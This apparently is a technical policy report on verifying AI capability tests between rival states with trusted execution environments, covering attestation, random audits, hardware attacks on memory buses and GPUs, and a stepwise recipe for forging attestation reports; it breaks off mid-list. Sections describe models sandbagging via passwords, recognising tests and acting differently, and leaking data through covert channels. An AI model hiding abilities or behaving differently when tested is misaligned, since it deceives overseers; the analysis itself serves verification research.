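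A sealed TEE would have prevented that incident, but it would also have removed the tools that made the test realistic. Connecting it to the internet would undo most of the protection in the states' agreement, because an agent that can visit websites can leak B's questions and perhaps A's weights. Live monitoring is also a problem, because anyone watching the agent sees both sides' secrets.

A and B could put copies of the target systems inside the protected area and have a program do the monitoring. This would work for testing whether an agent can break into a known kind of server, but it would be a poor test of whether the agent can find its own targets or deceive people.

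*Double Blind Evals* suggests that TEEs could help with such agents, because if a model altered its own weights or test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But a launch measurement does not detect later changes, so the test program would have to keep checking for them.

Human testers are just as hard to include in an evaluation inside a TEE. In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave and adapt each question to the last answer. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot with seven AI applications that combined automated model tests with red-teaming and field tests. If B's experts did the red-teaming, they would have to read the model's answers, which can carry far more information than a single score, and A could not make them forget those answers afterwards. A second AI model could do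 the red-teaming inside the TEE, but B would have to accept that it may miss what a biologist would notice.

B might also want to examine the model's internals or retrain it. Trask and colleagues note that some evaluators receive a model's weights so that they can study its internal activity. None of the trials attempted this in a TEE or checked whether the owner had trained its model to do badly on purpose.

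Nobody in the four trials tried to break into the machines. Schnabl and colleagues include attackers with physical access in their threat model, but they rely on memory encryption to stop such attackers and did not test whether it would. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that attestations are probably not enough on their own when a state controls the data centre. All four trials used machines in Microsoft, Amazon or Google data centres, and no participant had reason to think the company would attack its own hardware.

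## What an attested test result says about the model in use

Suppose A's model passes the test. The machine sends both states a signed message with the hash of A's weights, the hash of B's questions, the measurement of the test program and a score of 120 out of 1,000. If the hardware is sound, the message proves that the agreed program ran those weights on those questions and counted 120 correct answers.

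B's broader question is whether the AI that A uses and sells could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The low score rules this out only if the tested file is the one in use, A has no other model that is dangerous, and the score reflects a real lack of ability.

### Matching the tested file to the machines in use

Harack and colleagues describe a registry that lists each model's hash, developer, test results and total training compute. After the test, A and B would add the model to such a registry. Every machine that serves the model would then attest to the hash of the weights it loads, much as in the Attestable Audits design. If B finds that hash in the registry, it knows that this machine has loaded the tested file.

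This is a much bigger job than the test. B would have to approve the software on all of A's serving machines, and companies change that software far more often than A and B would change a test program. B can't skip this step, because unapproved software could answer some requests with a different model. Baker and colleagues warn of code that swaps in a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. A could also load the tested model, attest to it, and send requests from its own weapons laboratory to another model.

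Even a small change to the weights also produces a new hash, and B can't tell from the hash how much the model has changed. Compressing the weights, correcting the model's grammar in one language and fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples) on papers about pathogens would all produce a mismatch with the tested model's hash. A could hardly update its model if every new hash required a full test, but if A could update freely, the test result would no longer apply after the first update. The states would need rules in between, such as a short test after compression and a full one after any further training.

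A careless hashing scheme has the opposite fault of accepting models that it should reject. Gloria Z points out that a developer might understandably leave the order of the weights unspecified to hide the model's architecture. Suppose the scheme sorts the weights before hashing them. A tiny model with the weights (2, −1, 5) would have the same hash as one with the weights (5, 2, −1). If each model multiplies its weights by the inputs (1, 0, 0) and adds up the results, the first gives 2 and the second gives 5. A trillion weights can be arranged in so many ways that one arrangement could be a far more capable model.

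A hash of the weights file covers only that file. A could leave that file unchanged and load a small LoRA file of added weights beside it, or change the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The registry entry should therefore cover the whole package, and the approved software should load nothing else.

### Computing that A does not declare

A's attested machines could all run the tested model while other machines train a new one. A small share of a large data centre is enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 100 GPUs, or 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000, would reach it in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

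This assumes that the GPUs run at their theoretical maximum. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly achieves around half of it, which would increase the 116 days to about 231. At that speed, A could still reach the limit within a year using 0.63 per cent of the GPUs. B would have to account for more than 99.3 per cent of the data centre's capacity to rule this out.

Attestation doesn't provide such an account. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that existing tools can verify a workload's origin and isolation, but not how it uses the GPU's resources. Even the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its own activity. Harack and colleagues suggest adding one that would permanently record the hash of every model the chip loads and when it was loaded. But B would still have to trust the chip's secret key.

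They also propose a check that relies less on that key. B sends a GPU a random problem that the GPU can solve in about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model is already in its memory. Loading a large model takes seconds, so a GPU that is running something else cannot answer in time. B sends the problems to all of A's declared GPUs at once, so that one cannot answer for another. A trusted machine with a copy of the model checks the answers later. Even if A has extracted the chips' keys, it still has to replace each GPU it diverts with an equally powerful one that has the declared model loaded.

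Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem. Monfared and colleagues have tested simpler ones on real GPUs, including hash puzzles, large matrix multiplications and a check of whether data is in the GPU's own memory. When the GPU is also doing other work, its answers take measurably longer. The researchers call these delays rough indicators, not proof, and some of the puzzles use considerable power.

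B can't send problems to a GPU it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues propose finding hidden sites by tracking AI chips from the factory until their destruction and by using whistleblowers and intelligence services. They reason that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit that part. Making the TEE test more secure therefore does little for B if A can easily hide a data centre.

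### Checking a random sample of declared work

In the data centres that B knows about, A could declare each piece of work in a record. A record might state that a certain server ran model M on input X at a certain time and produced output Y, with hashes in place of the actual data. B could then have a trusted machine repeat some of the work and compare the results.

A has to commit to all its records before B chooses which ones to check. Otherwise A could prepare honest records for the chosen cases and invent the rest. A can make this commitment with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the records, pair by pair, into a single hash. If B later picks one record, A can prove that it was in the tree without revealing the others.

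Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance that B catches A. If a fraction p of the records is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. All k checks miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so B finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. B needs no more checks for a billion records than for a million.

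| Share of false records | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

Random checks detect large-scale cheating much more reliably than rare misuse. If A diverts 1 per cent of its GPUs and fills the gap with invented records, B will probably notice after a few hundred checks. But if A answers one request in a million with a forbidden model, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

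The sample also covers only the work A has declared, so B needs to know whether that work accounts for the data centre's capacity. This is difficult because, according to Baker and colleagues, chips can run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical speed. A could run a job efficiently, declare it as a slow one and use the spare time for undeclared work. It could also declare the same job twice, or submit a program containing calculations that A never carried out. B could search for duplicates, demand intermediate results and compare the declared total with readings from sensors outside the chips.

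A successful re-run can also mislead B. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that copies finished weights out of its data file. A trusted machine running this code would get exactly the declared result every time, although no training had taken place. B therefore has to check the code as well as the output.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

*Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs on different GPUs, even with the same input and random seed (the starting number that determines the model's random choices). B therefore can't treat every difference between the original output and the re-run as evidence of cheating, though that would be ideal.

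The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it processes together in a batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may be different.

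If B tolerates small differences, A can use them to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of its model's ordinary answers without failing a re-run. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which all the GPUs are busy and A controls every answer.

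If B tolerates no differences, it will accuse A unfairly. For example, if one honest record in 10,000 fails to match, B has a 27 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 3,200 checks.

The better solution is to make the computation exactly repeatable, and progress on this has been rapid. Cankaya and colleagues report that results already match bit for bit, even with many fast programs, if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software with its V4 model that gives identical results whatever the batch, apparently with little loss of speed. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another method, in which the GPU generates tokens at normal speed, recalculates them in a fixed order and releases them only if the two versions match. An operator can switch this on only for work that needs it, such as audits.

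A would have to record the software versions, random seeds and batches for all its work, and B would need the same type of GPU for the re-runs. This is inconvenient but feasible for two states, so rounding no longer looks like a fundamental obstacle to random checks.

### Models that hide what they can do

Even if A runs only the tested model, the hardest problem remains, which is that B needs to know the most that the model can do. Harack and colleagues observe that people often discover new abilities in a model for months after its release, so a test can only show the least that it can do. That is usually enough for a developer who wants to show that its model is capable, but not for B.

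A also has a reason to make the test misleading. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately performs below its ability, whether or not its developer trained it to. A could train its model to fail questions about pathogens unless they contain a password. The hash would be correct and the test program would run correctly, but the chip would sign a misleadingly low score.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides abilities on tests. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The first prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The second had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading answers, varying the questions and examining the models' internals. The second team judged only one of the five models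 correctly, and flagged all three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it judged two correctly.

Five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the experiment closely resembles B's situation because the first team was trying to deceive the second. The first team had only three or four members, whereas A could assign hundreds of people to the task.

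Simple forms of sandbagging leave traces. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed small models to do badly on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 8B complied by favouring certain positions in the list of options, regardless of their content. B could detect this by shuffling the options. But according to the paper, a more capable model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of a weak one. More capable models also seem better at hiding their ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers asked models to hit a chosen score on MMLU, and those that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging.

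### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave differently because it recognises a test, without any password from A. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. It measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. The study covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so today's models probably do better.

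Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unasked or act on it. Separate evidence suggests that they sometimes act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in which a model showed more covert behaviour when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced the thought that it was being tested. These experiments measured behaviour, whereas B is testing knowledge, so the effect on B's score could be smaller. It would matter most if the model had a reason to appear weak.

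B can't easily disguise its test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between clues in the test environment and clues in the task itself. B could remove many of the environmental clues by making the questions look like ordinary user requests. But if the model rarely receives detailed questions about weaponising a pathogen, the question itself could indicate a test.

One possible check is to ask the model harmless questions twice, once plainly and once with a note saying they belong to a test of dangerous abilities. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses this comparison on a model that researchers told to hide its dangerous abilities to avoid being modified. If A's model did much worse with the note, B would have good reason to suspect it of hiding abilities. If the scores were the same, B would learn less, because A could have trained its model to ignore such notes and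 underperform only on real questions about pathogens.

### Retraining the model and reading its activations

B could not retrain A's model or inspect its internals through an ordinary remote connection. In a TEE, an approved program can do both without showing B the weights. The evidence suggests that retraining is more useful than inspection.

Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. In the states' test, the program could make a temporary copy of A's model, train the copy on a few of B's questions with correct answers, and test it on the rest. It would then delete the copy and release two scores, from before and after the training. If each score ranges from 0 to 1,000, the two would reveal only about 20 bits of information.

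The training sometimes also improved the harmless models, so a higher second score does not prove that A cheated. But B mainly needs to know what the model can do, and it can use the higher score for that. The states would have to account for this when setting the pass mark, for example by giving public models the same training and seeing how they score.

B has good reasons not to rely on this completely. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. Training on tasks where the models had not been sandbagging did not restore the hidden ability, so B's examples would have to be very close to the real test. A would also know that B planned to retrain the model, so A could look for ways to make the ability harder to recover. Harack and colleagues point out that if the lock hides the ability completely, training may have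 no trace of it to strengthen.

The program could also read the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it works out an answer. Researchers train a simple formula, called a linear probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany deception. In the auditing game, a probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but it also gave false alarms for harmless models with odd habits, such as using double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary from model to model and have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of deception. B would have to adapt its probe to a model it had never seen, without seeing the activations itself. A probe could give B a reason to ask for more tests, but it would be weak grounds for accusing A.

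If none of these methods satisfies B, Harack and colleagues suggest limiting models to sizes below the smallest that could pose a serious threat. B could check a model's size without knowing what is hidden in it. However, the limit would have to fall as training methods improve, and A would lose harmless models along with dangerous ones.

### Abilities that A adds after the test

A model that could not answer B's questions may be able to answer them once A connects it to a search engine, a library of scientific papers or software for designing proteins. Adding these tools doesn't change the weights or their hash. B should therefore test the model with the tools that A plans to give it, and A should have to declare new tools as it would a new version of the model.

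Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem with systems made of several models. Each model might pass alone, but together they could do something that none could do separately. Harack and colleagues are unsure which tests would catch this. They suggest strict declarations of how data and instructions flow between models, so that A would have to show that a harmless-looking model does not direct more powerful ones. A could also train a stronger model on data written by one that has passed, and the stronger model would then need its own test.

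The states could partly address this by giving each result an expiry date. For example, A would have to repeat the test every six months, using its current tools and the best methods then available for bringing out hidden abilities. If the new test revealed a dangerous ability, A could withdraw the model from its own servers, but it could not recall weights it had already released to the public. B might therefore demand a stricter test before A publishes any weights.

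## Attacks by a state that holds the machine

A signed test score is only as reliable as the hardware that produced it. In the four trials, the machines stood in data centres whose owners had no reason to attack them. Between rival states, A or B may own the data centre, and the owner can open the server, attach instruments to it and practise on identical machines for years.

If B is such a host, it could steal A's weights. If A is the host, it could forge a passing result and read B's questions.

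### How capable the host is

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks attackers on a five-category scale of "operational capacity" (OC), which describes the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Category | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by a professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
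| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The people in an OC5 operation have expertise years ahead of anything public. According to RAND, the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. A rival's best AI model could easily be one of those priorities.

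Later work has kept this scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints it unchanged and applies it to the theft of research ideas. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI companies that want to withstand OC5. The task force behind it hopes to make that level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

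The host of a test is in an even better position than the scale suggests. RAND mostly considered a foreign state that has to steal weights secretly from a company's premises. It warned that a company would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services used the power of the state against it. The test machine is in a similar situation, because its host doesn't need to break in or avoid guards.

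RAND also cautions against judging a state's abilities by published attacks or by their price. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state can also reuse its tools and laboratories, so each later attack costs far less than the first.

Some of those tools exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND's experts disagreed widely about which attackers have a large supply of them. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw that could have been used as a zero-day against confidential computing. It was a weakness in how AMD's processors check the signature on microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's instructions. The security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that an attacker could use it to load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. If A had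 found the flaw first, B's rule about minimum firmware versions wouldn't have helped, because AMD would not yet have released a fix.

### Why memory encryption fails against someone at the machine

The best-documented physical attacks target the CPU's memory. A confidential virtual machine's encrypted data travels between the CPU and separate memory chips over wires called the memory bus, and the host can attach a device to them.

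Intel and AMD use an encryption method called AES-XTS. In simplified form, it calculates

C = E(K, a, P)

Here P is a block of data, a is its memory address, K is the key, E is the encryption function and C is the encrypted block, or ciphertext, that travels over the bus. C depends only on P, a and K, so the same data at the same address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext.

If the test program uses one fixed address to record whether the model's latest answer was right, an observer on the bus sees one ciphertext for "right" and another for "wrong". Without learning K, the observer can tell which answers received the same grade, although the states agreed to release only a total.

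The method also does not protect against replay, in which an attacker replaces a ciphertext with an older one. The CPU cannot detect that the old block is out of date. In principle, A could save the encrypted count of correct answers early in the test and restore it just before the program reports the score.

Older chips were better in this respect. Intel's first TEE technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that the SGX version for personal computers did not use this repeating kind of encryption, called deterministic encryption, but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up some of the protection to support a terabyte on servers. A virtual machine that loads a frontier model needs far more than 512 megabytes, so A and B couldn't just go back to the older design.

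*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that memory addresses travel over the bus unencrypted and reveal which parts of memory a protected program uses, and when. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of the equipment for attacking the bus at around $170,000. Defenders of TEEs could therefore argue that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such attacks.

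### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that ended that argument. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
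| What the device does | Reads the traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Reads the traffic |
| Intel | Extracted SGX's attestation key | Read and changed SGX's protected memory, and extracted a key used for attestation | Extracted keys that can sign SGX and TDX reports, from fully updated machines |
| AMD | Not attacked | Bypassed SEV-SNP's attestation | Extracted a program's signing keys from a SEV-SNP virtual machine |
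| NVIDIA | Not attacked | Not attacked | Passed GPU attestation for unprotected work |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they built the device from second-hand electronics. An attacker who has the attestation key can pose as a genuine SGX machine while running the program without SGX's protection and reading its data.

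Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the memory instead of only watching it. Its device makes two addresses lead to the same memory location, so the processor grants access to data that should be out of reach. Intel and AMD had already issued firmware against an earlier attack of this kind. That firmware looks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts, but the new device creates them later, according to the conference abstract reprinted by cysecstream (2026).

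WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, the guarantee that nobody has changed the data, according to the WireTap researchers (The Hacker News, 2025). For A and B, this roughly means that WireTap can steal secrets and Battering RAM can forge results, although an attacker who steals an attestation key can do both.

TEE.fail matters most for the states' test because it works on current server hardware. Chuang and colleagues, who presented it at a security conference in 2026, attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. The Intel machines had the status "UpToDate", so a careful B would have accepted their firmware. Intel's SGX and TDX reports both depend on a key held by one small Intel program, and the researchers recovered this key by observing a single signing operation.

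A can use the stolen key to sign a report for any computer, including one without a TEE. It could extract the key from any suitable Intel server it owns, without touching the machine it had shown B. If the agreement accepts only chips on a fixed list, A has to attack one of those chips, which will be in A's own building when A hosts the test.

The TEE.fail researchers forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, without breaking the GPU's own protection. They then ran two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, without any TEE, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. NVIDIA doesn't bind the GPU's report to a virtual machine, so B relies on the measured program to check that the GPU is connected to the virtual machine. If the CPU's report is forged, B can't rely on that check because it doesn't know which program is running.

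Better protection for attestation keys would not stop every attack. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from an application running in SGX, without using the machine's attestation key. On AMD's processors, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though its code guarded against timing attacks and AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, was switched on. In the states' test, the virtual machine's private key would be an obvious target for the host because it can unlock both the weights and the questions.

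The equipment fits within the budget of an OC1 attacker, the weakest category on RAND's scale. Developing the attacks took far more skill and time than such an attacker has, but a state could easily supply both.

### What the makers say

Neither Intel nor AMD disputes the results. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks, as it had stated in 2021. Against an attacker with physical access, the company promises only "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection". It therefore did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel also mentions that the security company Fortanix separately reported a potential replay attack.

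The TEE.fail attack did not change this position. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

NVIDIA's guarantee covers tapping the link between CPU and GPU but not opening the chip's package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That would deter a thief with one stolen GPU more than a state that can buy hundreds for practice. But the weights disappear from the GPU's memory when it loses power, so the state would have to keep the chip running while opening it.

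NVIDIA's protection also depends on the CPU's TEE, so a secure GPU can't make up for weak CPU security. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, the Huawei researchers' design, which leaves the CPU out of the trusted computing base.

The makers' position is consistent for a cloud service whose operator guards the building, but Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. This problem is more extreme in a test between states, where one of the states holds the machine.

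Some academic designs for checking AI models exclude physical attacks, as the makers do. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system that uses Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100 to prove properties of a large model, but excludes attacks on the memory bus and the physical swapping of GPUs. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey, recommends that anyone who claims physical protection state which attacks they tested, mitigated and excluded. A and B could require the same of whoever supplies the test machine.

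### Repairs since 2025

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

There are partial defenses against these attacks. Intel recommends an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, which adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode detects changed data, but it does not stop an attacker from reading memory traffic, which is what TEE.fail does. Programs can also avoid writing repeated values to memory, though The Hacker News reports that such software countermeasures are likely to add heavy overhead. A and B could accept a slow test, but they would have to protect every secret in the virtual machine this way, including those handled by NVIDIA's closed software.

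Commercial users have mostly responded by checking where a machine is. Some now demand evidence that it is in a reputable cloud company's data centre, or accept only individual processors they know are in a safe place. This works well for a company that trusts Google or Microsoft to guard the building. It doesn't help B if the machine is in A's building, because an accurate check would only show that A holds the machine.

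A lasting repair needs new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that suitable TEEs are one to four years away and might require new AI chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a "secure weight module", a device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as running the model on an input. This would remove the exposed memory bus and much of the code that A and B would otherwise have to review. But the module is still a proposal, and a state that held one could also attack it in a laboratory.

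### Timing, power and other side channels

A host that cannot decrypt anything can still measure the machine from outside. The time between an encrypted question and an encrypted answer suggests how long the answer was. A chip's power draw varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, and the host can measure it because it supplies the electricity. Encrypting the traffic between chips does not hide the timing or the power draw.

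Before confidential computing reached GPUs, researchers reconstructed AI models by recording traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. Gu and colleagues think that encryption now makes this harder, but Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack on CPUs, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's weights by observing how encrypted data changed. NVIDIA switches off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, but a state that holds the machine could still measure its power use with a meter on the power cable.

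RAND's experts disagreed more about side channels than about almost any other method of attack. It is still unclear how much of a large model a state could recover from the power use of a GPU in confidential mode. The amount depends on the equipment and on how often the attacker can repeat a measurement. B has only a few hours to take measurements in a single test, but if B may test every new version of A's model on B's own machine, it can collect them for years.

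Designers can make such measurements less useful by mixing random values into a calculation or keeping its timing constant. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* warns that these methods take a lot of resources and need testing against attackers who adapt. Releasing the score at a fixed time doesn't prevent these measurements, because the host can measure the machine directly.

### GPU flaws published in 2026

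Researchers published several attacks on NVIDIA GPUs in 2026. Three are relevant here, but none of the three targeted a GPU in confidential mode. They therefore show what could go wrong, and A and B would have to repeat them on the test machine to find out whether they work there.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. Customers can divide the GPU into partitions that should be isolated from each other, but the paper found that they share the hardware that decides when to move data from CPU memory to GPU memory. By measuring small delays, a program in one partition could identify which language model was running in another and estimate the number of tokens it was processing, with an average error of 4.6. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse. The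 experiments used ordinary containers that share one driver, not confidential virtual machines.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak between separate GPUs in the same server. Both GPUs use the same controller to reach the CPU's memory, so heavy traffic from one slows the other. From these delays, a program on the second GPU could estimate the length of the first GPU's answers and rank them by length almost perfectly. It could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy.

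The attack works only if the model constantly sends data to the CPU's memory. A commercial setup that sent data in short bursts leaked too little for it to work. The full method also failed on about a third of new runs. The attack worked across processes, containers and user accounts, but Song and colleagues did not try it on confidential virtual machines.

It would be a problem for the states' test if the host could tell which questions the model refuses. If B hosts the machine and the test has 1,000 questions, B learns up to 1,000 bits from the refusals, whereas a single score from 0 to 1,000 contains about ten. If A hosts it, A can use the refusals to guess which of B's hidden questions concern dangerous subjects.

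Both teams also built covert channels, in which a program inside a protected area deliberately sends data out by causing delays. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reached about 8,500 bits a second, and Song and colleagues reached 20. If B's test has 400 questions of 100 tokens each, at 17 bits a token, it contains 680,000 bits. The faster channel would leak the test in 80 seconds and the slower one in about nine and a half hours. A would need a cooperating program inside the machine, and A's secret model code could be one. At 8,500 bits a second, leaking a trillion weights of 8 bits each would take about 30 years, so a channel of this speed threatens B's questions much more than A's weights.

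The third attack is more powerful but was shown on hardware less like the states'. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer, in which rapid access to one row of memory cells changes bits in a neighbouring row. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, a program without special rights gained access to all of the GPU's memory. It could read another program's model weights, reduce a model's accuracy to zero by changing the GPU's code, and take over the host computer.

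The A6000 is older than NVIDIA's confidential mode, and the attack assumes that the owner has switched off error correction. Lin and colleagues did not attack server GPUs with HBM, where nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer. However, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected. A and B should keep error correction on, although this can slow GPUs like the A6000 by up to 10 per cent. They have another reason to be wary of secret model code, because a version of GPUBreach that worked in confidential mode would let such code rewrite the grading or read B's questions.

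### Theft or forgery, depending on the host

The same attack can serve different purposes in different hands. The table shows what the host could gain, and how good the evidence is.

| Attack | B hosts: risk to A's weights | A hosts: risk to B's test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the CPU's attestation key | B fakes a TEE and receives the key to all the weights | A fakes a TEE, reads the questions and reports any score | Demonstrated on fully updated Intel servers |
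| Extract other keys from memory traffic | B may obtain the key to the weights | A may obtain the key to the questions or the one that signs the result | Demonstrated for other programs on Intel and AMD |
| Change or replay memory | B may make the program release data | A may lower the score | Changes demonstrated on DDR4 servers; replay reported to Intel as a possibility |
| Use an undisclosed software flaw | B may enter the virtual machine and copy the weights | A may enter it and alter the test | Researchers regularly find such flaws, and makers then fix them |
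| Measure time or power | B learns about individual answers, and perhaps about the weights | A gets hints about the questions but cannot change the score | Timing leaks shown outside confidential mode; HyperTheft took weights from encrypted memory |
| Exploit weak isolation on the GPU | B needs hostile code on the GPU, which a joint review should prevent | A's secret model code may leak questions or change results | Not tested in confidential mode |
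| Open the GPU's package | B may read the weights | A may read the questions | Outside NVIDIA's guarantee, and likely to destroy the chip |

If A hosts, its weights stay in its own building and are fairly safe from B. But a capable A could send B valid signatures, the expected measurement and a low score without using a TEE or running any test, so B can't treat the attestation as independent evidence. Attestation would still detect mistakes by A's staff or cheating by a company acting without the government's support.

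If B hosts, A has no access to the machine, so faking a pass is much harder, although A can still train its model to hide an ability. B has more reason to trust a low score, but A has to send its encrypted weights to a building staffed by B's engineers. B could also forge a failing score to delay a rival. A would know something was wrong if its own tests gave a different result, but it could not easily prove this to other states.

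A false pass is also easier to repair than a theft of weights. B may later discover the false pass from a defector or from the model's behaviour, and can then demand a new test or leave the agreement. A cannot recover stolen weights, and may never learn that B has them. For a frontier model, A would therefore probably insist on hosting the test, which would give B the least reliable result.

A could extract the key months before the test, remove its equipment and put the server back together. Inspectors who visited A's site on the day of the test would find an ordinary machine, while A used the key on another computer. B would therefore also need to know who had held the processor since it left the factory.

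## Trust in the chip maker and its signing keys

Even a complete record of who has held a processor begins at the factory, where the chip maker installed the processor's secret key. The chip maker decides which keys count as genuine, so it can produce a false report without the chip, equipment and time that a host would need to attack the memory bus.

### Forging a report without a chip

B accepts a GPU's report because a chain of certificates leads from it to NVIDIA's root key. Whoever controls one of the upper keys can add false certificates to the chain. The forger would proceed as follows:

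1. It creates a key pair on an ordinary computer.
2. It uses NVIDIA's provisioner key to sign a certificate stating that the new public key belongs to a particular GPU.
3. It writes a report with B's random number and the measurements B expects, and signs it with a key that the new one certifies.
4. It forges the CPU's report in the same way with a key from Intel or AMD.

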